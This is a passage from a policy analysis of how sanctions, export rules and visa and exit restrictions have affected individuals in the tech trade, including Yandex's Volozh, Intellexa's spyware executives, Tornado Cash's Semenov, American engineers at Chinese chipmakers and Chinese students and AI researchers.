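Volozh said nothing in public about the invasion for almost a year and a half. In August 2023 he called it "barbaric" and stressed that he had lived in Israel since 2014, according to RFE/RL's *EU Removes Yandex Co-Founder Volozh From Sanctions List*. The Moscow Times' *EU Lifts Sanctions on Yandex Co-Founder Volozh* (2024) reports that he also accepted a share of responsibility for his country's actions. Within days, his lawyers asked the EU to delist him.

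Volozh's request for relief from EU sanctions was a test case for other businessmen. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Founder of Russian tech giant Yandex Arkady Volozh seeking EU sanction relief* (2023), which summarises a Financial Times report, quotes a source close to Volozh as saying that hundreds of them were watching how Brussels would respond. Until then, the banker Oleg Tinkov, whom Britain had sanctioned, was the only person to have had sanctions lifted for opposing the war.

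The EU removed Volozh from its sanctions list in March 2024 without giving reasons in the official document, according to Interfax's *EU removes former Yandex CEO Volozh from sanctions list*. His statement may have persuaded the member states, but he was also about to cut his ties with Yandex's Russian business, which a group of investors had agreed to buy, according to Reuters' *Yandex cofounder Arkady Volozh to be removed from EU Russian sanctions list* (2024). Executives who wanted to follow his example could not tell whether they had to speak out, sell their companies or do both. The EU objected that Khudaverdyan still helped to run Yandex, which suggests that the sale mattered at least as much as the statement.

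Yandex's parent company completed the sale in July 2024. Russian rules required it to accept a price at least 50% below market value, so Volozh and the other shareholders took a large loss. The parent kept several businesses outside Russia, renamed itself Nebius Group and made Volozh its chief executive. Nebius rents out computing power for AI, and in September 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17.4 billion.

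Volozh therefore had a very good alternative outside Russia. The EU listing had been an obstacle to it, since a sanctioned man could hardly run a Dutch company that needed Western banks, investors and chips. But the sanctions alone did not drive him from Russia. He had emigrated long before they were imposed, and the war had already halted trading in Yandex's shares in New York and led many of its engineers to move abroad. He might well have split the company even if the EU had not listed him, though perhaps he would have kept quiet about the war.

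### The people who sold Predator

Predator is spyware that infects phones and gives its operator access to messages, contacts, location and the microphone. A network of companies called the Intellexa Consortium sells it to governments. Customers have used it against journalists, opposition politicians and American officials.

In July 2023 the Commerce Department put four of Intellexa's companies on the Entity List. On 5 March 2024 the Treasury froze the assets of Intellexa's Israeli founder, Tal Dilian, his associate Sara Hamou and five companies. Franceschi-Bicchierai reported that the United States had previously targeted spyware companies but never the people who head them. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024) describes Dilian as the "architect" of the spyware tools and Hamou as an offshoring specialist who managed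 companies and rented an office in Greece.

The Treasury sanctioned Dilian under the executive order on malicious cyber activity, which it later applied to the exploit broker Operation Zero. The order covers people "responsible for or complicit in" cyber activity that threatens the United States and takes personal data or trade secrets for gain. Intellexa's customers chose whose phones to infect, so the Treasury was punishing Dilian largely for what other people did with his product. The head of an AI company could be sanctioned on similar grounds if a foreign security service used the company's model for hacking.

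Dilian had many ties to the West. OFAC (2024) recorded an address for him in Champéry, Switzerland, and a second citizenship besides his Israeli one. The companies it listed with him were in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. In a Haaretz article that Reader Supported News reprinted as *US Sanctions Former Israeli Intel Officer Behind Spyware Firms*, an unnamed source in the Israeli spyware industry said the listing proved that Washington could reach people who had moved their business to Europe or the Gulf.

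Officials listed five more people and another company that September, saying the consortium had kept selling. SecureWorld (2024) names the people as Felix Bitzios, Andrea Gambazzi, Merom Harpaz, Panagiota Karaoli and Artemis Artemiou.

### A visa ban without names

The U.S. State Department created a lighter penalty that could reach many more people in the spyware trade. Its *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy to Promote Accountability* (2024) introduced visa restrictions in February for people involved in the misuse of commercial spyware. TechTarget reported that the restrictions also apply to people who profit from such misuse, and to the spouses and children of both groups. The department first used the policy in April 2024, and Piracy Monitor's *Predator spyware perpetrators blocked, sanctioned by US Treasury Department* reports that thirteen people were affected.

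Officials said the policy could apply even to people whose citizenship normally lets them enter the United States without a visa, according to PBS's *U.S. rolls out visa restriction policy on people who misuse spyware*. US visa records are confidential, so the State Department was not expected to name anyone.

Because of this secrecy, banks and future employers do not know about an engineer's restriction and cannot punish her for it, so she avoids the informal penalties that made SPND "radioactive" in Iran. If the policy later stops applying to her, there is also no public listing to harm her reputation. But an engineer who helps to build Predator cannot rule out that officials have already restricted her, and she may worry about whether her children will be able to study in America. Outsiders cannot study the policy's effect because they do not know who the thirteen were or whether any of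 them changed jobs.

### Did Intellexa stop selling?

The American security company Recorded Future tracks the servers that Predator's operators use. Its *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* reports that activity fell significantly after sanctions and repeated exposure by researchers, then partly recovered. The company found fewer operators than before, but also a new one in Mozambique that had become active in the first half of 2024, around the time of the first listings.

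It is hard to say how much sanctions contributed to the decline. Operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo stopped about two weeks after Recorded Future published its findings on them in September 2024, and the company thinks publicity was probably the reason. But the Treasury announced its second round of listings in those same two weeks. The suspected operator in Angola also became inactive at about that time, then resumed in early 2025. Another group of servers, possibly linked to an eastern European country, ran only from August to November 2024, and Recorded Future suggests that the September sanctions may have ended it.

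Server activity is also an imperfect measure of sales, since a government may keep using spyware it bought years earlier. Google's researchers addressed sales directly, concluding in December 2025 that Intellexa had "adapted, evaded restrictions, and continues selling digital weapons", as quoted in a letter from five US senators (Office of Senator Bennet, 2026). Google attributed to Intellexa at least 15 of the 70 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) that its analysts had documented since 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*. The count begins three years before the listings, so it is better evidence of Intellexa's skill than of its resilience under sanctions.

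Amnesty International's *Journalism under attack* (2026) adds a newly discovered case in Angola and concludes that the system kept operating until 2025 despite sanctions on the company's senior executives. Amnesty could not identify the customer.

Intellexa adapted much as Li Fangwei's network had. In *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, Vögele (2025) traced more companies linked to a group of Czech firms, including one that seems to have shipped Intellexa's products to customers. According to an earlier Recorded Future report, the listed director of one Czech company was a pensioner who had never heard of Intellexa. Vögele expects sanctions to make it harder for such companies to get technology and technical support, which may push them towards personal devices and informal suppliers. After activity resumed in 2024, he told CyberScoop that this did not prove the sanctions had failed, since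 Intellexa had been forced to dismantle some of its exposed infrastructure.

There is little evidence about ordinary engineers, and the best of it concerns a backend developer in Skopje, one of four former Intellexa workers whom Vögele partly identified. He had worked for a "stealth mode" company tied to Cytrox, the Intellexa subsidiary that developed Predator, and later joined another European cybersecurity firm. The Treasury had not listed him, and his work on spyware did not stop him from finding a new employer. Vögele does not say why the developer moved, and some apparent departures from Intellexa may not be real. The Greek outlet Inside Story reported that several former Intellexa employees had links to three other companies, which allegedly served as intermediaries for paying staff.

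### Three people come off the list

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed Hamou, Gambazzi and Harpaz from its sanctions list. It told Satter that they had petitioned for reconsideration and had each "demonstrated measures to separate themselves from the Intellexa Consortium". Hamou had been on the list for almost 22 months and the other two for just over 15.

If that account is accurate, the listings worked as the Treasury intended. In its March 2024 announcement, the Treasury said that sanctions aim "to bring about a positive change in behavior" and explained how to apply for removal. Three people then left a sanctioned business, applied and were removed from the list.

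The Treasury did not publish its evidence, however. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now asked for proof that the three had stopped working with Intellexa, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. The Record, which belongs to Recorded Future, reported that it was unclear whether the three still held their old roles. On 10 December, Senate committee staff had asked for a briefing on Intellexa's evasion of sanctions, but the Treasury lifted the sanctions on the three before the staff received one. In February the five senators demanded an explanation.

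Even if these three did leave Intellexa, the company may have lost little. Treasury had described Hamou as a corporate manager and Gambazzi as the owner of a company that handled transactions and held distribution rights. Other people could register companies and sign invoices in their place. Harpaz was a top executive and may have been harder to replace. Dilian, whom Treasury credited with the technology, stayed on the sanctions list.

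In February 2026 an Athens court also convicted Dilian, Hamou, Bitzios and a businessman, Giannis Lavranos, over the use of Predator in Greece. It sentenced each to more than 126 years, of which they would serve at most eight, and suspended the sentences pending appeal, according to Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026). The offences dated from 2020 and 2021, so Hamou's conviction does not contradict the Treasury's claim that she had since cut ties with the company.

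Dilian called his conviction unfounded and refused to be a scapegoat. *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he said the technology had been sold only to governments, which were responsible for how they used it. Eight victims are suing him and others for €1 million each. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) reports that he admitted in an Israeli court filing to selling Predator to the Greek authorities, and that a lawyer for the victims has used this to seek a new investigation. Anyone who left Intellexa after 2022 may have been as worried about Greek prosecutors as about OFAC.

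### The developer of Tornado Cash

Roman Semenov, a Russian programmer, co-founded Tornado Cash with two others. It is a "mixer", a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. The founders published the code and in 2020 gave up the ability to change the core programs, which would keep running whether or not anyone maintained them.

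OFAC listed Tornado Cash itself in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. The code-hosting site GitHub suspended Semenov's account the same day, although OFAC had not yet listed him. A month later OFAC clarified that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, which reduced the legal risk for other developers.

On 23 August 2023 OFAC listed Semenov for materially supporting both Tornado Cash and the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking unit. Prosecutors unsealed an indictment against him and his co-founder Roman Storm the same day. The government alleged that, beyond writing code, the founders had run and promoted the service, profited from it, and known that criminals were using it. Police arrested Storm in Washington State, while Semenov was abroad and stayed there.

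In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the unchangeable programs. The court reasoned that IEEPA allows the president to block property, and that these programs don't qualify because nobody can own or control them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025 but left Semenov on it, even though one of the two grounds for listing him was his support for Tornado Cash. The ruling did not help him because a person can own property and the allegation about North Korea still stood.

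Semenov had no obvious way to get off the sanctions list. He could not switch off the core programs or recall the published code, and he would be arrested if he went to the United States to clear his name. In August 2025 a US jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. Semenov's decision to stay away is weak evidence of what sanctions do, since the indictment alone would have kept him out of the country.

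A researcher who had released a model's weights for anyone to download could no more recall them than Semenov could recall his code.

### Americans in China's chip industry

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department barred "US persons" from supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China without a licence. Like the ban on dealing with listed people, the rule applied to US citizens and permanent residents even if they lived abroad. Support included servicing equipment and arranging deliveries, even of goods with no American content. The rule took effect five days later, and wilful violators risked up to 20 years in prison.

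The rule was a class-based restriction that applied to people because of their nationality or residence, without any finding about them individually. Many of those affected were Chinese-born engineers who had trained and worked in the United States, become citizens there, and returned to run or advise Chinese companies. China does not recognise dual nationality, so they had generally lost their Chinese citizenship when they became Americans.

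Companies reacted within days. The Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American engineers to stop work on the affected projects. The Financial Times reported that the memory-chip maker YMTC had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. Employers handled much of the enforcement, and some engineers probably never had to make the choice themselves.

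Nobody appears to have published a full count of those who left. In October 2022, the Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. That figure indicates how many leaders the rule might affect, but it omits ordinary engineers and staff of unlisted firms, and some of the 43 may have had duties that the rule allowed.

Some of them stayed. The best-known is Gerald Yin, who spent two decades in Silicon Valley before founding the toolmaker AMEC in Shanghai in 2004. AMEC's 2024 annual report listed his nationality as Chinese, while earlier reports had listed it as American. Yin was about 80 and had little need to start another career in California. He may have had other reasons for changing nationality, but the rule had made his American citizenship a serious obstacle to doing his job.

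Americans at YMTC had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship, a starker choice than most listed people face. An American who resigned could keep his citizenship, his house in San Jose and his chance of a job at another chip company. One who renounced his citizenship could stay at work, but he would need a visa to visit his children in America and might not get one. Permanent residents had less to lose, and could escape the rule by giving up their green cards and staying out of the country.

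In October 2023 the department exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, provided the companies had no Chinese majority owner. ASML's American engineers no longer faced this ban, though other export controls still applied. Americans employed by Chinese chipmakers were not exempt.

### Why some left and others stayed

The cases differ in what people had to lose abroad, whether they could get free of the measure, and what their home state could offer them to stay.

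| | Stake abroad | Way out | Reward for staying | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volozh | Large: home in Israel, Dutch parent company | Delisted on request | Small, as he had already emigrated | Resigned, condemned the war, left the Russian business |
| Khudaverdyan | Unclear | Resignation was not enough | A role at Yandex, if the EU is right | Resigned his posts and sued |
| Hamou, Gambazzi, Harpaz | International business careers | Delisted on petition | None evident | Left Intellexa, according to the Treasury |
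| Dilian | Large: Swiss address, European companies | Open to petition | None evident | Defended his business |
| Semenov | Unclear | Blocked in practice by the indictment | Unclear | Stayed out of the United States |
| Americans in Chinese chipmaking | Citizenship, often family and property | Resign or obtain a licence | Large: jobs and a route back to Chinese nationality | Many stopped work; some changed nationality |

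A large stake abroad did not always make a person give in. Dilian had as much to lose in Europe as most AI executives would, but his fortune came from the business the Treasury wanted to stop. Volozh could sell the Russian part of Yandex and still have a company to run. An engineer whose skills are useful to many employers is more like Volozh in this respect, but without his money or lawyers.

Having a usable way out seems to have mattered more. The EU and the United States listed ten people in these cases, and at least four have since come off the lists. All four asked the listing government to remove them, and all four could point to a break with the business. The chip engineers had the clearest terms, since the rule stated what they had to stop doing and imposed no penalty on those who stopped in time. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because people who had already partly left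 a business, or had never been central to it, would find it easiest to leave and to convince officials that they had left.

China had the most to offer of the home states. It could give a returning engineer a senior post, public money and a nationality to replace the one he gave up. Russia could make departure costly, as it did when Yandex sold at half price, but it had little to offer a founder whose life and ambitions were elsewhere. Israel had no comparable project for Dilian, but he kept working because foreign governments would still pay for what he sold.

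## How have the United States and China restricted researchers' travel?

A US visa rule bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers because of where they have studied or worked. Unlike people covered by the American chip rule, they can't avoid it by changing what they do now. Officials appear to have refused fewer than 2,000 applications a year under the visa rule, but it has probably kept many more people from applying. China has begun to require some AI researchers at private companies to get permission before they travel abroad.

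The United States and China tend to restrict the travel of the same kind of person at different ages. American officials may refuse entry to a 22-year-old graduate whom China would allow to leave. Ten years later, when a Californian company wants to hire her, Chinese officials may stop her from leaving.

### Whom Proclamation 10043 covers

*Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) suspended the entry of certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from 1 June 2020. It applies to F visas, which are for students, and J visas, which are for exchange visitors, including many postdocs and visiting scholars. Applicants are ineligible if they have ties to a Chinese institution that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian and military institutions.

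The tie can be a job, a course of study, research at the institution or on its behalf, or funding. Jobs, studies and research count even if they ended long ago, while the text mentions only current funding. A student could therefore remove a funding tie by giving up a state scholarship before applying, but a bachelor's degree from the institution would still count.

The proclamation's opening paragraphs justify the rule by citing the danger from students and researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army. The clause that bars people is much wider, covering anyone with a tie to a qualifying institution, including those who had no involvement with its military laboratories.

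The rule does not apply to people coming for an undergraduate degree, permanent residents of the United States, or the spouses of Americans and permanent residents. Officials can also admit someone whose field would not help military-civil fusion, or whose entry would be in the national interest.

The proclamation covers only two visas, so its effect depends on who invites the researcher. Suppose that OFAC had never listed Lin, the engineer in Hefei, and that she wanted to return to California as a visiting scholar on a J visa. A consular officer could refuse her because of the laboratory she works for. If a start-up sponsored her for an H-1B, the visa for skilled workers, the proclamation would not apply, though the officer might find other grounds for refusal. It also would not apply if she attended a conference on a business visa. The proclamation therefore restricts visits to university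 laboratories, which publish most of their work, more than jobs at companies that keep theirs secret.

### How a consular officer applies it

The proclamation names no institutions and does not explain what counts as implementing or supporting the strategy. It defines military-civil fusion as Chinese efforts to "acquire and divert foreign technologies" for the armed forces. Read literally, this definition would exclude a university that designs missiles using only Chinese know-how. In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) point out that other parts of the US government define the term differently, some so broadly that almost any Chinese institution could qualify.

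The secretary of state has "sole discretion" to decide whom the proclamation covers, and consular officers apply criteria that are not public. A year after it was issued, 41 American education associations were still asking the State Department to explain its scope.

In an invented case, an American university admits Wei, a graduate of Beihang University in Beijing, to a doctorate in machine learning. The visa officer first notes that he is a Chinese national with a Beihang degree who is seeking an F visa for graduate study. Beihang almost certainly counts because it is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities under China's industry ministry with long-standing ties to the defence industry. Wei's field probably counts too, since AI was already on the State Department's list of sensitive technologies in 2002. Unless Wei has an American wife or an official thinks his admission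 is in the national interest, the officer refuses him, without anyone having to decide whether he has done military research or intends to.

Zwetsloot and colleagues think the vagueness is probably deliberate, because if Washington published a list of institutions, the Chinese government could send people through others. But it also leaves applicants to guess which institutions count. China Daily's *Students hit out at US visa refusals* collected complaints from students' chat groups in 2021. According to one member, a student lost his visa because he had gone to a high school affiliated with Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons. Another applicant mentioned a short exchange programme at Harbin Institute of Technology, believing that only full enrolment would matter. China Daily is a state newspaper and the stories are second-hand, but the proclamation's wording is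 loose enough to allow both results.

A refused visa applicant has little chance in court. The proclamation creates no enforceable rights, and American judges rarely review a consular officer's decision. The Supreme Court has repeatedly recognised that Congress's power over immigration is strongest over who may enter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026). Eighteen students brought a class action over the proclamation in June 2022, and a federal judge in Illinois dismissed it a year later.

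### How the definition changes the number of students affected

The best estimate of the rule's reach comes from Zwetsloot and colleagues, who had to guess which universities it covers. They chose eleven civilian universities on the Entity List, including all of the Seven Sons, and used the reports that Chinese universities publish on what their graduates do next. In 2019 the eleven had 86,109 graduates, of whom 8,779 continued their studies abroad, including an estimated 2,847 in the United States.

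That last figure is less precise than it looks. Four of the universities reported how many graduates went abroad but not how many chose the United States, so the researchers applied the average share at the other seven, 32%. These four universities account for nearly half of the 2,847 students. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics alone accounts for about a quarter, because it sent an unusually large number of graduates abroad. If 19% of those graduates chose the United States, as at another of the Seven Sons in the same city, the total would fall by about 300.

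Zwetsloot and colleagues nevertheless treat 2,847 as a minimum. The figure leaves out students who worked for a year or two before applying, and anyone officials might exclude because of a past employer or a Chinese government scholarship. They suggest, with low confidence, that the rule would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Unnamed officials had given The New York Times and Reuters the same range when the policy came out, so the upper end is hardly an independent estimate.

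The number grows quickly if officials count more universities. The table adds two groups that Zwetsloot and colleagues also examined. The first group is on the Commerce Department's Unverified List, which is for institutions that have not satisfied the department's checks but seem less risky than those on the Entity List. The right-hand column uses a survey of people who earned American doctorates in 2017 after a first degree in China.

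| Universities that count | New students in the US per year | Share of Chinese-educated PhD graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven on the Entity List | 2,847 | 10% |
| Those, plus five on the Unverified List | 3,721 | 14% |
| All of those, plus the ten that send most PhD students | No estimate | 54% |

The ten universities in the last row include Tsinghua and Peking, which train many of China's best AI researchers. Other researchers have found military-affiliated laboratories at some of the ten, so the proclamation's wording would allow officials to include them. One unpublished decision about what "supports" means could therefore raise the share of doctoral students affected from a tenth to more than half.

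The government and its critics also compared the estimate with different totals. Officials said that the rule affected about 1% of Chinese students, and 3,000 to 5,000 is about 1% of the roughly 370,000 then in the country. But many of those 370,000 were undergraduates, whom the rule exempts, and most of the others had arrived in earlier years. Zwetsloot and colleagues compared the estimate with the 18,732 Chinese students who started graduate programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in autumn 2019, and got 16% to 27%. This figure is more useful to a professor recruiting a research group.

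About three-quarters of those affected were probably planning to pursue master's degrees, which usually take one or two years. Only about 800 a year would have started doctorates. Doctoral students matter more to AI because they do much of the research in university laboratories and often stay to work for American companies.

### Revocations and refusals

The State Department first used the proclamation against students who already had visas. By September 2020 it had revoked more than 1,000.

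Revoking a student's visa does not by itself end the right to stay in the United States, because a visa only lets its holder ask for admission at the border. A doctoral student in Boston whose visa the State Department revoked could go on training models in her laboratory unless the Department of Homeland Security started removal proceedings, which Zwetsloot and colleagues describe as rare. But if she flew to Harbin for her father's funeral, she could not come back to finish her degree. A ban on entry therefore gives students already in the country a strong reason not to leave.

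Refusals are harder to follow because the government has changed how it reports them. The State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* for fiscal 2020 lists 107 findings of ineligibility under the proclamation on a separate line. The number is small because the rule had been in effect for only four months when the fiscal year ended on 30 September, and consulates had suspended routine visa work for much of that time. The reported figure for fiscal 2021 was 1,964, although consulates did not resume processing student visas until May 2021.

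In its table for fiscal 2022, the State Department no longer listed the proclamation separately. It gave one combined total for all proclamations that suspend the entry of a class of foreigners. Its *Grounds for Refusal Under the Immigration and Nationality Act* for fiscal 2023 did the same.

| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Findings of ineligibility |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Proclamation 10043 | 107 |
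| 2021 | Proclamation 10043 | 1,964 |
| 2022 | All such proclamations | 1,764 |
| 2023 | All such proclamations | 1,209 |
| 2024 | All such proclamations | 1,102 |

The State Department probably moved refusals under Proclamation 10043 into the combined total, which would make the figures from 2022 onwards upper limits. The figures count applications for temporary visas, so a person who applied twice may appear twice. Few applicants got a refusal reversed. The department recorded 48 reversals in fiscal 2024, some of which may have concerned refusals from earlier years.

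The decline since 2022 might mean graduates of the Seven Sons have learned not to apply. It might also reflect fewer refusals under other proclamations, such as the pandemic travel restrictions.

The number of refusals is well below the estimate of 3,000 to 5,000, which was meant to include people who never apply because they expect a refusal. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought these people might be the majority. If the rule blocked 3,000 students in fiscal 2024, at least 1,900 of them stayed away without being refused. This calculation is rough because it compares recent refusals with enrolments from before the pandemic, when more Chinese students may have wanted to come.

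If it is even roughly right, the rule is a considerable deterrent to applying to American universities, but it gives people no reason to avoid working for the Chinese armed forces. Wei would give up on studying in Pittsburgh or Boston, and whatever he did next in China would not affect his chance of a visa.

### Past affiliation and personal conduct

American officials could already refuse a visa under a long-standing rule if they had reason to believe that the individual applicant intended to engage in espionage, sabotage or the illegal export of technology. They made 586 such findings about temporary visa applicants of all nationalities in fiscal 2020 and 136 in fiscal 2024. Before the proclamation, the State Department had complained to Congress that its powers were inadequate for dealing with Chinese students who seemed to be a risk. Officers have almost no evidence for judging the intentions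 of a 22-year-old with a good degree and no record.

A separate US law from 2012 bars Iranians who come to study for a career in Iran's energy sector or in nuclear work there, and officers applied it 80 times in fiscal 2024. Like the Dutch rules on Iranian students, it singles out sensitive subjects, but it also depends on what the student plans to do. An Iranian engineer can argue that she wants to design wind turbines in Texas, and the officer must decide whether to believe her.

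The visa restrictions on the spyware trade also depend mainly on conduct, so an engineer could avoid them by refusing to work on Predator. Wei could have avoided Proclamation 10043 only by choosing another university at 18, possibly years before the proclamation was issued.

Future students do have that choice, which is the best argument that the rule could work as a deterrent. If ambitious teenagers knew that attending Beihang would rule out an American doctorate, some would go elsewhere, and the Chinese defence industry would have fewer good graduates to recruit. But the Seven Sons are elite institutions, and Zwetsloot and colleagues note that nobody knows how much their students consider military ties when they enrol. Teenagers would also need to know which universities the rule covers, and the government has made this harder to predict.

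### Wider restrictions since 2025

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". The party has about 100 million members, so the policy could have covered many more people than the graduates of eleven universities. President Trump changed course within weeks, saying during trade talks that Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them.

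The government also targeted students of many other nationalities. It reportedly revoked or terminated thousands of student visas in 2025 under a programme called "Catch and Revoke", according to the Congressional Research Service. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that visas for Chinese and Indian nationals together fell by about 84,000 from the same period in 2024, mostly because fewer students and workers came. Proclamation 10043 can explain very little of this fall, since it does not apply to Indians and officers refuse at most one or two thousand people a year under it.

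A rule change by the Department of Homeland Security in July 2026 may matter a good deal to doctoral students. Students and exchange visitors used to be allowed to stay for as long as their programme lasted. Quaggin (2026), in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*, reports that the department's final rule admits them for fixed periods instead. American doctorates in mathematics and computer science took a median of 5.7 years in 2017, so a student admitted for less time than that will have to ask for more before she graduates. Her request gives officials another chance to examine where she studied before. The rule would also weaken the position of the student in Boston with the revoked visa, who could previously stay without asking for more time as long as she remained enrolled.

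A week later the Pentagon expanded a separate blacklist of foreign institutions, known as the Section 1286 list after a provision in a 2019 defence act. The list now has 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the additions include Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of the country's most prestigious civilian universities, and that the department did not give its evidence against individual institutions. Researchers with Pentagon funding may not collaborate with listed institutions or use their equipment.

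The Pentagon's list governs research funding, not visas, but a consular officer looking for institutions that support military-civil fusion could easily use it. Since November 2026, visa applicants have reported online that officers refused them under Proclamation 10043 because of universities on the list that had not previously caused visa problems. These reports are unconfirmed, but if they are accurate, the consequences could be large. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong alone accounted for 319 of the Chinese-educated doctoral graduates in the 2017 survey, more than half as many as all eleven Entity List universities combined.

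A teenager who chose Fudan in 2022 because it was not one of the Seven Sons would have chosen sensibly but might still be refused a visa. Each extension of this kind gives students less reason to believe that avoiding military-linked universities will help them get a visa, and so less incentive to avoid them.

### What happens to the students who are refused?

The proclamation's effect on China's military research depends on where the blocked students went, but the official figures don't cover what happened to them after they were refused. Zwetsloot and colleagues counted the people the rule would block but did not track where they went, and took no position on whether the policy works. Studies of Chinese-born scientists who left the United States cover only people who had been able to enter.

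According to the universities' employment reports, about two-thirds of the graduates who left the eleven universities to study abroad in 2019, before the proclamation, chose a country other than the United States. The share was about four-fifths at Nanjing University of Science and Technology and just over half at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Since many graduates already studied in other countries, a student planning to take an American master's degree could probably have found a course elsewhere, unless she had already turned down her other offers.

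An AI doctorate in the United States is harder to replace, because many of the field's leading academic groups are there, along with the companies that hire their graduates. A place in another country may not lead to the same jobs. Wei might do equally good work in Toronto or Singapore, or he might decide that a doctorate at Beihang, with good equipment and a supervisor he knows, is better than his second-best foreign offer.

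A refused applicant who stays in China may take a job that further reduces his chances of studying at an American university later. Many graduates of the Seven Sons join state defence companies or the armed forces, which is one reason American officials took notice of these universities. When Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote, Huawei was the most common employer of graduates from China's best universities, and they expected American officials to treat a job there as another disqualifying tie. Even an ordinary job in telecommunications could therefore give officials a second reason to refuse him.

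Opinions about the policy mostly depend on how many people are in Wei's position. Anja Manuel and Kathleen Hicks, whom Zwetsloot and colleagues quote, argued that it "makes perfect sense" to keep people out of certain research programmes, but warned that a broad reading would affect thousands with no military ties and send talent to China or other countries. The policy could also be too narrow, because other Chinese universities do defence work and may not be covered.

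The employment reports could help to settle this, since many list how many graduates go abroad and some include their destinations. One could compare the Seven Sons with similar universities that the rule did not cover, before and after 2020, to see whether fewer Seven Sons graduates went abroad overall or they just went to different countries. The comparison group would be essential because the pandemic disrupted everyone's plans in the same year. It would be much harder to find out what the graduates who stayed worked on, since few defence laboratories publish staff lists.

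### China's limits on leaving

The American rule is published, though its key terms are obscure. Much of the public evidence about China's controls on AI researchers comes from unnamed sources.

China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, allows central government departments to stop a citizen from leaving if they decide that the departure might harm national security or interests. Officials have held the passports of some academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies for years, but their interest in the staff of private AI companies seems to be new.

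The first reports of Chinese restrictions came in early 2025, when The Wall Street Journal wrote that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The second fear was understandable, because Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request in 2018. People could still go, but they had to report their plans in advance and tell officials afterwards whom they had met.

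A stricter case followed in April 2026. Manus, an AI company started in China and headquartered in Singapore, had agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, reports that Chinese officials demanded that Meta undo the purchase and barred Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. These exit bans targeted particular people over a particular deal, and they suggest that a foreign headquarters protects a company's founders only while they stay outside China.

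The most far-reaching measure came to light in May. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that Chinese government agencies had started to require people in advanced AI work whom they consider strategically important to get approval before travelling abroad. The restrictions reach private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and are said to cover founders, researchers and executives. The report relies on anonymous sources familiar with the matter, and Nusca notes that it is unclear whether seniority or the type of job determines who needs approval.

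An approval requirement is milder than an exit ban. DeepSeek's researchers might routinely get permission to attend a conference in Vienna, and nobody outside the system knows how many requests officials turn down. But the requirement gives officials control over the trips that matter most here, which are trips to interview for jobs abroad. A researcher can hardly tell her employer and the authorities that she needs a week in San Francisco to interview at a rival laboratory. She could say she was going to a conference and then stay, but she would have to think about her family at home and whether she could ever visit them again.

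Like the American visa rule, the requirement leaves people unsure whether it covers them. A mid-level engineer at Alibaba may not know that officials consider her strategically important until they refuse her request to travel. An engineer who suspects she is about to become important has a reason to go abroad while she still can, or to turn down a promotion. Chinese researchers overseas have a reason to stay there. Someone with a Stanford doctorate who is considering a job at DeepSeek now has to accept that she may not be able to leave China if she changes her mind.

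This could hurt Chinese companies in the long run, as Nusca suggests. Damien Ma, who directs the Carnegie Endowment's China centre, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for retaining talent. That may well be true of people who have yet to choose a job, but travel restrictions could be enough to keep a senior researcher who is already in Hangzhou.

### When both governments restrict the same person

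A visa ban does little harm to someone who cannot leave their country anyway. Suppose Lin wants a career in California but thinks there is only a one in ten chance that Chinese officials would let her go. Her expected loss from an American visa ban is then about a tenth of that of a colleague who wants the same career and is free to travel, and the threat of a ban deters her about a tenth as much. The United States could increase the penalty by persuading Britain, Canada and Singapore to refuse her as well, but those refusals would also matter only if she could leave China.

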